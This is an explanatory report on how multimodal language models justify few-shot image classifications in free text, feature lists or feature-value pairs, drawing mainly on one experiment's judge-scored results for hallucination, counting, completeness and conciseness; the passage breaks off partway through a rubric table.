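# Feature lists, feature-value pairs and free text as explanations of few-shot classifications

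## Few-shot classification and the explanations that come with it

Few-shot classification is the task of assigning an input to one of several classes from a few labelled examples of each class. Large language models, including those that read images as well as text, can do this without retraining. A user puts the labelled examples and a new input in the prompt and asks for the new input's class. The same prompt can ask the model to justify its answer in free text, as a feature list or as feature-value pairs. Free text is ordinary sentences with no prescribed structure. A feature list is made of short noun phrases that name observed features. Feature-value pairs name attributes and their values ("petal colour: yellow"), sometimes with IF-THEN rules for the classes. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, asked four image-reading models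 for each of these forms on the same images, and their experiment supplies much of the evidence on how the forms compare.

### Classifying from examples in the prompt

Suppose a user wants a model to tell daffodils from buttercups. The prompt contains one photograph labelled "daffodil" and one labelled "buttercup", which together form the support set. They are followed by an unlabelled photograph, called the query, and the two names as options. The model replies with one of the names.

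A task with two candidate classes and one labelled example of each is a 2-way, 1-shot task. More generally, an N-way, K-shot task has N candidate classes and K labelled examples of each, so the support set contains N × K examples. A 4-way, 5-shot prompt, for instance, has twenty labelled images before the query. More classes make the task harder, partly because a random guess is right only one time in N. More examples per class help show which features are typical of the class. With only one photograph of a daffodil, it is unclear whether pale petals belong to the species or just to that plant, and five photographs make this clearer.

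The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout this process, and whatever the model takes from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt does. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual prompt for images, which gives each support image with its class name, then the query image, then a numbered list of the options. The paper measures accuracy as the share of episodes in which the model picks the right class, using 1,000 episodes per dataset, each with its own sample of classes and images.

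The term "few-shot" describes the prompt, not the source of the model's knowledge. If a model was trained on images from the web, those images very probably included daffodils, and the word "daffodil" in the list of options may be all it needs to classify one. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing the support images. On standard datasets, most of the models they tested were close to perfect without them, and often did better with no examples than with one per class. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the class names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, which forced the models to work from the pictures. On more unusual material, such as Lego bricks and Egyptian hieroglyphs, the models did badly without examples and clearly better with them.

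This makes any explanation that comes with a few-shot answer harder to interpret. A model may justify "daffodil" by comparing the query with the labelled photographs even though it could have named the flower without them. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues told their models to rely only on visible evidence, but they acknowledge that their set-up cannot show whether a model reasoned from the examples or recalled what it learned in earlier training.

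### Explanations written by the classifier

A self-explanation is an explanation of a decision written by the model that made the decision. The term excludes explanations by a person or a second model, as well as methods that work from outside the model, such as deleting parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Self-explanations are easy to obtain and need no technical training to read, which accounts for much of their appeal. But Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that the same process generates both the explanation and the answer, and that it has no separate access to how the answer came about. A self-explanation therefore needs checking just as the label does.

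A few-shot prompt can also include explanations. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, added written explanations to the labelled examples and found that this often raised accuracy on classification tasks. In this report, the examples have only labels, and the model writes the explanation as part of its reply.

The model may write that explanation before or after the label. The order matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and what the model has already written. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls the two orders "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain". In explain-then-predict, the label can depend on the explanation, though it need not. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, works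 this way. In predict-then-explain, the model has already written the label, so the explanation can only account for it.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, give a label-first example. A user asks for the sentiment of the sentence "I hate waking up early", and the model answers "Negative". The user then asks which word mattered most, and the model answers "hate". The request for an explanation can't have affected the label, because it came afterwards. When a single prompt asks for both, the request could affect the label even if the model writes the label first, because the request is already in its input. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that asking for an explanation may influence the decision itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, varied the order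 of label and explanation at random across 18 models, while the reply template of Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues puts the explanation first.

### Where the formats come from

These formats were used earlier in research on text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations, most of them written or marked by people, and sorted them into three classes. Highlights are parts of the input, such as words or sentences, that serve as evidence for a label. Free-text explanations can use any words. Structured explanations are also in natural language but follow some constraint, such as a fixed set of inference rules or a chain of separate facts. In one example, a dog is running on a race track, and the false claim is that it is running around its yard. A highlight marks the relevant words in the two sentences, while the free-text explanation reads "A race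 track is not usually in someone's yard." The classes apply only loosely to images. A feature list is roughly equivalent to a highlight, but a photograph has no words to mark, so the model has to supply its own and can name things that are not there. Feature-value pairs with rules are structured explanations. The classification has also changed with the technology. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies highlights, free text and chain-of-thought reasoning as the forms in common use.

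For some years, the main way to get free-text explanations from a model was to train it on ones people had written, which were slow and expensive to collect. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* that a few examples in a prompt could be enough. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, between 8 and 24 solved and explained examples and had it explain a new one. Crowdworkers then chose between GPT-3's explanation and an existing human-written one for 250 items from each of three datasets.

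The outcome depended heavily on the examples. When these came from the datasets, the workers preferred GPT-3's explanations on only one dataset, CoS-E, whose human explanations of commonsense answers are often ungrammatical. When the researchers wrote the examples with care, GPT-3 won on CoS-E by 78.9% to 7.2%, with the rest tied. It drew roughly level on ECQA, a better-written set of explanations for the same kind of question (45.7% to 44.5%), and stayed behind on e-SNLI, which concerns whether one sentence follows from another (40.7% to 49.6%). GPT-3 had received the correct answer along with each question, so the workers were judging how well it could justify a label it was given rather than how well it could explain its own decision.

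### Five qualities, and an ambiguous word

Suppose the model labels the query as "daffodil" and gives this feature list: yellow petals, a trumpet-shaped centre, a green stem. A reader can ask at least five questions about the list.

- Accuracy to the image is whether a viewer can see everything the explanation mentions in the query image.
- Completeness is whether the explanation mentions every relevant feature of the input.
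- Conciseness is whether the explanation is free of anything a reader could remove without losing meaning.
- Discriminativeness is the share of the named features that separate the chosen class from the other candidates.
- Faithfulness to the model is whether the explanation names what caused the model's decision.

If the photograph shows all three features, the list is accurate to the image. It is incomplete if the narrow leaves are visible and matter. Its discriminativeness is low because buttercups also have yellow petals and green stems, so only the trumpet tells the two flowers apart. If the alternative were a white tulip instead of a buttercup, the yellow petals would also help tell the flowers apart, even though the query and the explanation would be the same. The photograph is not enough to determine whether the list is faithful to the model, because the model's answer may have depended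 on the grass in the background even if the trumpet is plainly visible.

Researchers use the word "faithful" for two of these qualities. The usual definition in work on explaining language models comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In work on images, the word often has a different meaning. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses "visual faithfulness" for reasoning that agrees with what the image shows, and reports that correct answers can come with visually false reasoning.

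In *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish "perceptual" from "behavioral" faithfulness. In one of their examples, a model calls a bicycle yellow, apparently because of a yellow bus nearby, and then answers "yellow". They class the reasoning as perceptually unfaithful but behaviorally faithful. The second label is somewhat generous, because it rests on the reasoning agreeing with the answer, which is weaker evidence than showing that the stated reason produced the answer. Below, "accuracy to the image" means that an explanation is true of the picture, and "faithfulness to the model" means that it is true of the decision process, whatever terms a particular study uses.

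### How researchers score explanations

Explanations can't simply be marked right or wrong as labels can, so someone has to judge them, and large experiments produce thousands. Many researchers now use a model judge, a language model that scores explanations against a written rubric. The judge in Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues' experiment received the query image, the candidate labels, the classifier's reply and a description of the requested format, and returned whole-number scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

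Under the rubric, an explanation scores 5 for accuracy to the image if it contains no invented features, 4 if it contains one, and 1 if the invention is severe. Discriminativeness depends on the share of features that single out the chosen class. The score is 1 if none do, 2 for up to a third, 3 for up to two thirds, 4 for more than two thirds but not all, and 5 for all. The daffodil list, with one useful feature in three, would get a 2. A one-point difference therefore means different things on different scales, and the steps within a scale need not be equal. A format that averages 4.4 on one quality and 3.7 on another is not necessarily better at the first.

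Averages also vary with the choice of images. The standard error estimates the typical distance between a sample's average and the average over an unlimited supply of similar cases. It equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation (spread) of the individual scores and n is their number. If a model classifies 90 of 100 queries correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is about 3 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side, here 84% to 96%, is a common rough guide to where the true accuracy lies. Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries. When two formats are tested on the same images, comparing them image by image can detect smaller differences than their separate standard errors suggest. The standard error measures only chance variation, so adding more images will not correct a judge that consistently favours one style of writing.

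Researchers often use the Spearman rank correlation, written ρ (rho), to check whether two sets of scores agree. It replaces each score by its rank and measures how closely the two rankings match, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relationship to −1 for the reverse order. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. If a judge and a person rank five explanations identically except that they swap the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Tied scores share an average rank, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the ranks.

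Because ρ depends only on the order of the scores, a judge that always scores one point below a human reader can reach a ρ of 1. But if nearly every explanation earns a 5, judge and human may give identical scores to most items and still show a low ρ, because the ranking depends entirely on the few items that differ.

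## The three formats and the experiment that compared them

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues gave their four models the same opening instructions and changed only the part that described the explanation. "Free text" and "feature list" in their results therefore refer to the specific wording of that part, and another researcher could use the same names for quite different requests.

### What the models had to write

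The shared instructions told the model to work out which visible features distinguish the classes in the labelled examples, compare the query with those examples, and choose one label from the options. It could use only visible evidence, not outside knowledge, hidden assumptions or speculation. It had to put each part of its reply between named tags, which let a program find the label. The model received all of these instructions, including the one to look for distinguishing features, even when it only had to return a label.

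For free text, the researchers asked the models for a "concise natural language explanation grounded only in observable visual evidence". Their description of the method says the explanation should also state why the evidence supports the chosen class "over the alternatives". In the appendix's prompt template, the corresponding sentence breaks off after "supports the selected", so it is unclear whether the models were asked to compare classes. The researchers liken this condition to chain-of-thought prompting, although it asks for a brief justification rather than a series of worked steps.

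For the feature list, the model had to extract "only the smallest sufficient set" of critical, concrete, observable features needed to support the classification. Each bullet point had to be a short noun phrase. The prompt ruled out full sentences, causal explanations, narrative reasoning and abstract interpretations, so the model could name a feature but not explain why it mattered.

The request for feature-value pairs had three steps. The model first listed the critical features of the query, each as an attribute with a value. It then used patterns in the labelled examples and the query to write a small "knowledge base" of IF-THEN rules for all the candidate classes, ideally one rule per class. Finally, it named the rule whose conditions the query met (the rule that "fires") and briefly explained why. In this step it could refer only to features it had already listed and could not discuss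 the other rules.

The prompt in the first step awkwardly specified features "present only in the Query Image". Taken literally, this would exclude any feature the query shares with a labelled example of its own class. The researchers presumably meant that the list should describe only the query, leaving the labelled images for the rules.

The experiment had two further conditions. In one, the model gave only a label, which provided a baseline for accuracy. In the other, it wrote axioms in Description Logic, a formal language for defining classes and recording facts about individual things. The language is restricted enough that a program can always work out whether a conclusion follows. A model using it might define an oxeye daisy as anything with white petals and a yellow centre, state that the query has both, and name the definition that yields the label.

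The researchers treat the five conditions as a scale of increasing formality, from the bare label to the axioms. They wanted explanations that people can read and programs can check, and they wanted to know how far along the scale current models could go. The three formats in the middle are the ones most users would consider, and they differ in more than formality.

### One flower in three formats

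In an invented example, a prompt contains one labelled photograph of an oxeye daisy, with white petals around a yellow centre, and one of a sunflower, with yellow petals around a brown centre. The query is a photograph of another oxeye daisy.

A model writing free text might reply:

> The flower has white petals around a yellow centre, which matches the oxeye daisy rather than the sunflower.

As a feature list, the reply might be:

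> - white petals

With feature-value pairs and rules, it might be:

> Features
>
> - petal colour: white
> - centre colour: yellow
>
> Rules
>
> - IF petal colour = white AND centre colour = yellow THEN oxeye daisy
> - IF petal colour = yellow AND centre colour = brown THEN sunflower
>
> Rule check
>
> - The oxeye daisy rule fires because the petals are white and the centre is yellow.

All three replies support the same label and are true of the photographs, but they differ in content as well as layout. A change in layout alone would turn "white petals" into "petal colour: white" and leave the rest of the content the same.

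The feature list has a single item because the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient set. White petals already rule out the sunflower, so the colour of the centre is unnecessary. The yellow centre would be enough on its own too, so two models could both follow the instruction and have no feature in common. Listing both colours would describe the flower more fully but follow the instruction less closely. The right length also depends on the other candidates. If a white lily were added, white petals would no longer be enough, and the list would need the yellow centre or something else that the lily lacks.

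Only the feature-list prompt asked for a minimal set. Free-text explanations had to be concise, but they could still mention both colours. The feature-value prompt asked for "critical" features and a "small set" of rules, but did not tell the model to stop once it had enough to justify the label.

Only the feature-value reply describes the sunflower. The free-text reply names it without saying what it looks like, and another free-text reply could leave it out. The feature list has no place for it. The rules must cover every candidate, so in a 4-way task the model also describes the three classes it doesn't choose.

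These extra descriptions help a reader who does not know the classes. Someone who has never seen a sunflower can tell from the two rules that both petal colour and centre colour distinguish the flowers. The phrase "white petals" alone helps only a reader who already knows that sunflower petals are usually yellow. But the descriptions also give the model more chances to be wrong. With one labelled photograph per class, the sunflower rule is based on a single flower, and the next sunflower may have a greenish centre.

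The rules also let a reader check whether the reply is consistent. If the model had listed the petals as yellow and then said that the daisy rule applied, the contradiction would be obvious even without the photograph. But this check is less strict than the notation suggests, because the prompt only required the model to find the rule or rules "best satisfied" by the query. An old daisy with white petals and a brown centre, for example, would meet half of each rule. A program that applied the rules literally would return no label, but a model could still choose one and call it the best match.

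Because of these differences, we can't assume that layout alone explains a gap between two formats' scores. If feature-value pairs do better on discriminativeness, for example, the cause may be the notation or the requirement to describe every class. A researcher could separate the two by asking for the same content in different layouts. For example, a prompt could ask the model to write a paragraph describing each candidate class in ordinary sentences and then choose the description that fits the query. The experiment has no such condition, so its scores compare whole instructions. The scores are enough for choosing between these particular prompts, but they are weaker evidence about prose and lists in general.

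The explanation comes before the label, so the formats also differ in how much the model writes before it answers. In the daisy example, the feature list has two words before the label, while the feature-value reply has two features, two rules and a rule check.

### The models and the images

The researchers chose the four models for variety in origin, size and kind of access: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 26B from Google, Qwen3 VL 8B from Alibaba, and LLaMA 4 Scout from Meta. Gemini is proprietary, and the other three have downloadable weights. Qwen3 VL is the smallest of those three, with just under 9 billion weights. LLaMA 4 Scout has 109 billion but uses only 17 billion at a time, and Gemma 4 uses 4 billion of its 26 billion.

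They set the temperature to 0 for all four. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely piece. This makes replies more repeatable, but the results therefore show little about how much an explanation would vary between runs at an ordinary setting. The researchers define Explanation Reproducibility as the overlap between the features that a model names in repeated runs, but leave measuring it to future work.

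Stronger models have appeared since. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four models tested, in June 2025, and in October 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called the company's strongest model. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's collection of Google's notices to developers, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since 1 December 2026, so anyone who repeats the experiment through Google's service under the old name will test a different model. The other three models can still be run from their weights. It is unclear how far the findings apply to newer models, especially since the four tested already differed widely in how well they handled the more formal requests.

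The images came from four standard datasets. Oxford Flowers 102 contains 102 flower species, and Oxford-IIIT Pets contains 37 breeds of cat and dog. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues chose these two partly because their classes have many features that a model can describe. The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) has 47 classes of texture, such as "striped" and "bubbly", and tests whether a model can describe surfaces as well as objects. CIFAR-10 provides a coarser contrast, with low-resolution pictures of objects in ten broad categories. The material could affect the formats differently, because a flower has petals, a centre and leaves, which fit easily into a list of noun phrases, whereas a texture often has no separate parts to name.

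Each task had two, three or four candidate classes and either one or five labelled examples of each. This gives six configurations, with 2 to 20 labelled images in the prompt. The 1-shot tasks test whether one example per class is enough for the model to classify the query and explain the result. The 5-shot tasks test whether more examples improve both the label and the explanation.

The researchers drew the support sets once, with a fixed random seed, and reused them for every model and condition. A blurred or unusual query appears under every format, so researchers can compare the formats image by image.

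### What the judge saw and scored

The judge was gpt-5-thinking-mini, a medium-sized OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The researchers gave it the query image but none of the labelled examples, to save computation. In the daisy example, it could confirm that the query has white petals, but it would have to rely on its own knowledge of sunflowers to judge whether the labelled sunflower has a brown centre. The researchers expected such knowledge to be enough for the classes in their datasets.

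This limitation affects feature-value pairs more than feature lists. A feature list normally makes claims about the query alone, and the judge can check all of them. In a feature-value reply to a 2-way task, one of the two rules describes a class that the model did not choose, and in a 4-way task three of the four rules do. The judge had less visual evidence for scoring those rules.

The researchers told the judge to ignore whether the label was correct and consider how well the explanation supported it. In early trials they had seen a model identify a flower's species correctly but give the wrong number of petals, so they wanted to measure the label and the explanation separately. The judge scored each explanation on nine qualities.

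| Quality | What earns a score of 5 |
|---|---|
| Textual Groundedness | The explanation omits none of the key concepts in the image |
| Hallucination Free | The explanation contains nothing that the image does not show |
| Concept Counting | Every count in the explanation matches the image |
| Comprehensibility | A non-expert can read the explanation without difficulty |
| Conciseness | Nothing could go without a loss of meaning |
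| Specificity | Every feature is precise, concrete and non-generic |
| Local Discriminativeness | Every feature separates the predicted class from the other candidates |
| Instruction Following | The reply meets every requirement in the prompt |
| Logical Coherence | The sentences form a flawless deduction |

Textual Groundedness corresponds to completeness, Hallucination Free corresponds to accuracy to the image, and Local Discriminativeness corresponds to discriminativeness. None of the nine assesses faithfulness to the model, because the judge had only the finished reply and no evidence of what caused the label.

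"Local" means that only the candidates in the task count. The researchers also define a global version, which tests whether a feature separates the class from every other class in the dataset, but they did not score it because it requires knowledge beyond a single task.

Some of these qualities fit certain formats better than others. For Textual Groundedness, an explanation should mention every key concept in the image, but the feature-list prompt told the model to mention as few features as it could. The reply "white petals" might get full marks for Conciseness but lose points for Textual Groundedness because it names only one feature. Instruction Following also covers different requirements in each format. A free-text reply had few rules to follow, whereas a feature-value reply had to cover every class, use only visible features, and add nothing new in the rule check.

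Feature lists had the highest average score for Logical Coherence, 4.89 out of 5, even though its definition concerns how sentences build on one another and the feature-list prompt prohibited full sentences. The judge had a description of each format and apparently adjusted its standard accordingly. A Logical Coherence score may therefore mean something different for a list than for a paragraph.

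### How many trials there were

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of its sample size. In the description of the design, each support set came with one query, and the researchers chose the number of support sets so that its product with the number of classes was always 12. This gave six sets for 2-way tasks, four for 3-way tasks and three for 4-way tasks. With two values of K, there were 26 sets per dataset and 104 across the four datasets, which matches the 104 observations reported in the captions for each combination of model and format. On this count, the four kinds of explanation would have produced 1,664 trials across all models.

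There were 4,608 trials with explanations, according to the appendix on checking the judge against people. That is 288 for each combination of the four models and four kinds of explanation, including the axioms.

The published results are consistent with 288 queries rather than 104. For a proportion p measured on n independent queries, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). LLaMA 4 Scout classified 88.5% of the queries correctly in the label-only condition, with a reported standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The formula gives 1.9 points for 288 queries and 3.1 points for 104.

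The results for individual configurations support the same conclusion. If a 4-way configuration had only three queries per dataset, a model's accuracy could only be 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%. The paper reports figures such as 58.3% and 91.7%, which are 7 and 11 out of 12, so each configuration seems to have had twelve queries.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers drew one query from each class for every support set, instead of one query in total. The paper does not say so, but this accounts for all the numbers.

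| Classes in the task | Support sets per dataset, for each K | Queries per set (inferred) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The total is 36 queries for each value of K, or 72 per dataset and 288 over the four datasets. The 104 in the captions would then be the number of support sets. The researchers may instead have drawn twelve separate support sets for each configuration, in which case the queries are independent and the description of the design is wrong.

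If several queries shared a support set, they were not fully independent. For example, if the labelled photograph of the daisy is blurred, a model may misclassify both the daisy query and the sunflower query that comes with the same examples. The researchers give this as a reason for using one query per set, because treating related queries as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

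The size of the effect depends on r, the correlation between the results of two queries that share a support set. When every set has m queries, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance for independent queries. For the mixture of set sizes in the table, the multiplier is 1 + 2r. If r were 0.25, the variance would be 1.5 times as large, and LLaMA's standard error would rise from 1.9 to 2.3 points. If queries from the same set always succeeded or failed together, r would be 1 and the standard error would be 3.3 points.

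Blurred or unusual support images probably affect comparisons between formats less than they affect each format's average. All the formats used the same support sets, so a blurred daisy would tend to lower the results for each of them, and much of its effect would cancel out in the difference. Effects that vary with the format would remain. For instance, an unusual photograph of a sunflower may do more harm to a feature-value reply, in which the model has to write a sunflower rule from it, than to a feature list that mentions only the daisy's white petals.

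## Whether the explanation is true of the image

An explanation can leave out most of the image and still be accurate, but one invented detail makes it partly false. The Hallucination Free rubric gives 5 for no false claims, 4 for one, 3 for "few" hallucinations, 2 for "major" ones and 1 for "severe" ones. The higher scores depend on the number of false claims and the lowest on their severity, so it is unclear whether a single severe hallucination should score 4 or 1.

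### Right label, wrong petals

A model can label an image correctly and still give a false explanation. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues found that a model miscounted the petals of a flower it had identified correctly, and their appendix describes a similar case in which the explanation gives five petals but the image shows six. A program that checked only the label would count both replies as successes, even though the explanations would mislead a reader who trusted them.

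One possible cause is that the model recognises the species and then reports its usual number of petals instead of counting them. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of error in five leading models of the time. The models correctly answered every question about ordinary pictures of familiar things, such as animals, logos and flags. On altered pictures, such as a chicken with three legs, their accuracy averaged 17%, and about three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version instead of the picture. Accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points when the researchers added the subject's name to the image. A few-shot prompt also supplies names, because it lists the candidate classes. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues do not report whether the wrong petal count was the usual one for the species, so this explanation of their example remains a guess.

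A model might also make the opposite mistake, correctly describing white petals and a yellow centre but then answering "sunflower". The label would be wrong, but the description would deserve full marks for accuracy to the image.

Across datasets, the accuracy of the labels was only loosely related to the truth of the explanations. The models classified about 99% of the flowers correctly and about 93% of the cats and dogs, but their explanations scored slightly higher for Hallucination Free on the cats and dogs (4.71) than on the flowers (4.64). These scores are averages over all four kinds of explanation, including the axioms.

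### How the formats scored

Free text had the lowest average for Hallucination Free, while the other two formats were nearly level.

| Model | Free text | Feature list | Feature-value pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.49 | 4.77 | 4.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.61 | 4.91 | 4.88 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 4.35 | 4.83 | 4.81 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 4.40 | 4.72 | 4.57 |
| All four | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 |

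Free text scored lowest for every model, trailing the feature list by between 0.28 points (Gemini) and 0.48 points (Qwen). Chance is unlikely to explain this. The overall gap of 0.35 points is nearly ten times its standard error if we treat the scores as independent. Shared images and examples could make the true standard error larger, but even if it were three times as large, the gap would still be more than three times the standard error.

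The order of the other two formats is much less certain. Feature lists scored higher in three models and feature-value pairs scored higher in Gemini, but most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is LLaMA, where the list scored 0.15 higher, a little over twice the standard error of the difference.

The averages also limit how common false claims could have been. An explanation with a false claim loses between one and four points. Free text averaged 0.54 points below a perfect score, so the judge must have found fault with between 14% and 54% of the free-text explanations. The same calculation gives 5% to 19% for feature lists and 6% to 23% for feature-value pairs. The true figures are probably nearer the upper limits, because only a severe fault would lose four points.

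### Fewer claims, fewer chances to err

Feature lists may score well simply because they contain fewer claims. The rubric doesn't adjust for the number of claims, so an explanation with one error in two claims can get the same score of 4 as an explanation with one error in ten.

If each claim has a probability p of being false, independently of the others, an explanation with n claims is entirely true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, this probability is about 0.73 for three claims and 0.35 for ten. The longer explanation is much more likely to lose marks for a false claim, even though the model is equally reliable on each claim.

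If one point were deducted for every false claim and the error rate were the same in both formats, free text would need about 2.8 times as many claims as a feature list to produce the observed averages (0.54 ÷ 0.19). That is plausible for some replies, because the feature-list prompt specified the smallest sufficient set. But Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues do not report the number of claims per explanation, so nobody has tested whether length explains the difference in their data.

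Research on image captions shows that the effect can be large. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) studied captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older and smaller model than those in the central experiment. About 22% of the captions mentioned at least one object that was not in the picture, although only 7% of all object mentions were false. The researchers then shortened the captions by comparing the probability the model assigned to each sentence with the image and with a blank input. They kept the opening sentence and cut the caption at the first later sentence for which the image made too little difference. The share of captions with a false object halved to 11%, but the share of false mentions fell only to 5.8%, so most of the apparent improvement came from the captions being shorter. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* corrects for length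 by dividing the rate of faulty captions by average caption length, and counting claims would allow a similar correction here.

The fixed error rate of 10% is a simplification. In the captions that Han and colleagues studied, 6.7% of opening sentences that mentioned objects included a false one, compared with 19.9% of sentences from the fourth onwards. If explanations behave the same way, a short list not only makes fewer claims but also leaves out those most likely to be wrong. Errors may also occur together. A model that mistakes one flower for another could get the petals, centre and leaves all wrong. If errors always coincided, ten claims would all be true 90% of the time, the same as for one claim.

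In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that models invent objects because they have to keep adding to a description after running out of things they can recognise, rather than because of length itself. In separate tests, they cropped pictures to about a third of their area, and put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes left the model with less to add, and false objects appeared earlier in its answers. This is only indirect evidence of the cause, since the tests measured where the errors occurred. If the researchers are right, the instruction to give the smallest sufficient set helps by letting the model stop once it has named what it can see, and a padded list would lose much of the benefit.

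### What prose makes room for

The number of claims can't easily explain the scores of feature-value pairs. A reply in this format usually makes more claims than a feature list because it gives rules for every class, yet its average score was only 0.04 points lower. The judge may have given the rules little weight, since it was not shown the labelled examples behind them. If it did weigh them, the result suggests that the kind of claim matters as well as the number.

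A sentence can compare, interpret and relate things, which a short noun phrase usually does not. "White petals" can be wrong about a colour or an object. "The petals are broader than the sunflower's, which suggests a daisy" adds a comparison and an inference, and either could be wrong even if the petals are plainly visible. The feature-list prompt ruled out interpretation. The feature-value prompt was less strict but still confined most of the reply to attributes and values.

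Other studies have found that error rates vary with the kind of claim. *HALP* (2026) reports that eight image-reading models made errors on 11.9% of questions about attributes, such as colour, and 7.9% of questions about objects. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that models of the time had more trouble with relationships between objects than with the objects themselves. Prose may therefore contain riskier claims. However, the contrast between prose and lists is not simple, because feature lists and feature-value pairs consist largely of attributes, which also had a higher error rate than objects.

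Free text may also have lost marks for true claims. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues give the example "unlike the other examples, this flower has broader petals". The judge was given only the query image, so it could not check such a comparison and may have counted it as a hallucination. They acknowledge that Hallucination Free scores are sensitive to whether the judge is shown the labelled images.

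A fairer comparison would divide each explanation into separate claims and give a judge all the images. If free text and feature lists then had the same share of false claims, the number of claims would be enough to explain the gap. If free text had a larger share, the researchers could check whether its errors were concentrated in comparisons and interpretations. Without such a comparison, the Hallucination Free scores support only the conclusion that someone who receives a feature list from one of these models is less likely to read something false than someone who receives free text. They do not establish that the models interpret the images more accurately when they write lists.

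### Getting the numbers right

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues scored numerical errors separately, under Concept Counting. This score depends on the share of countable features for which the explanation gives the correct number.

| Share of countable features counted correctly | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Up to 33% | 2 |
| 34% to 66% | 3 |
| 67% to 99% | 4 |
| All | 5 |

The researchers introduced the score to capture errors like the one about the petals. They describe it as distinct from Hallucination Free, but a wrong petal count is also a claim that the image contradicts, so a judge could reasonably deduct marks under both.

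Brevity affects this score differently. An explanation whose only number is wrong scores 1 for Concept Counting, whereas one with one wrong number out of four scores 4. The rubric does not cover explanations that mention no numbers. A judge would probably give them a 5 because they miscount nothing, which would make avoiding numbers the safest way to score well.

Free text and feature lists both averaged 4.68, and feature-value pairs averaged 4.37. Feature-value pairs scored lowest for each model, but the size of the drop varied widely. LLaMA's score fell from 4.56 for free text to 4.00 for feature-value pairs, while Gemma's barely changed (4.63 to 4.61).

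The feature-value format may be responsible. A model writing free text or a feature list can mention "white petals" without counting them. Once it writes "petal count" as an attribute, it has to supply a value, even if some petals are hidden or blurred. This explanation assumes that the models chose numerical attributes more often in this format, since the prompt did not call for numbers and "petal colour: white" would also have satisfied it. The rules could also lead to judging errors. A rule for a class that the model did not choose may contain a number that is correct for that class but does not match the query, and a careless judge could mark it wrong.

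Models often get such numbers wrong. In *HoloCount*, Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) tested more than twenty models on counting, including the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 VL from the central experiment. It answered 78.0% of simple counting questions correctly, such as how many apples are in a picture. Its accuracy fell to 37.4% when the picture contradicted the familiar number, as with a three-legged cat. The highest score on these contradictory pictures was 73.6%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Most photographs of flowers are less misleading than these, so the 78.0% figure is probably the better guide to how well Qwen3 VL counts petals.

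A neat layout can make such mistakes harder to notice. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models could extract information into JSON, a standard format of named fields and values. Most models usually produced valid JSON, but for images even the best model got only 67% of the values right. A reader also can't tell from "Petal count: 5" whether the model counted the petals or remembered the number.

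There is strong reason to be cautious about the Concept Counting scores. When Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had a second model judge the same explanations, its rankings on this quality correlated with the original judge's at only about 0.17, the lowest of the nine qualities. Agreement with human scorers was also weakest on Concept Counting. The researchers concluded that the two judges were partly measuring different things because they applied different criteria for what counts as a countable feature. With another judge, the 0.31-point gap between feature-value pairs and the other formats could therefore shrink or reverse.

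## Completeness and conciseness

A model that gives no numbers can't miscount, but its explanation contains less information. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues scored omissions under Textual Groundedness, their measure of completeness, and padding under Conciseness. Completeness and conciseness conflict whenever an image shows more than a reader needs to tell the classes apart.

### Two rubrics applied to a daisy

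| Score | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No key concept is missing | Nothing could go without a loss of meaning |
| 4 | One is missing | One sentence could go |
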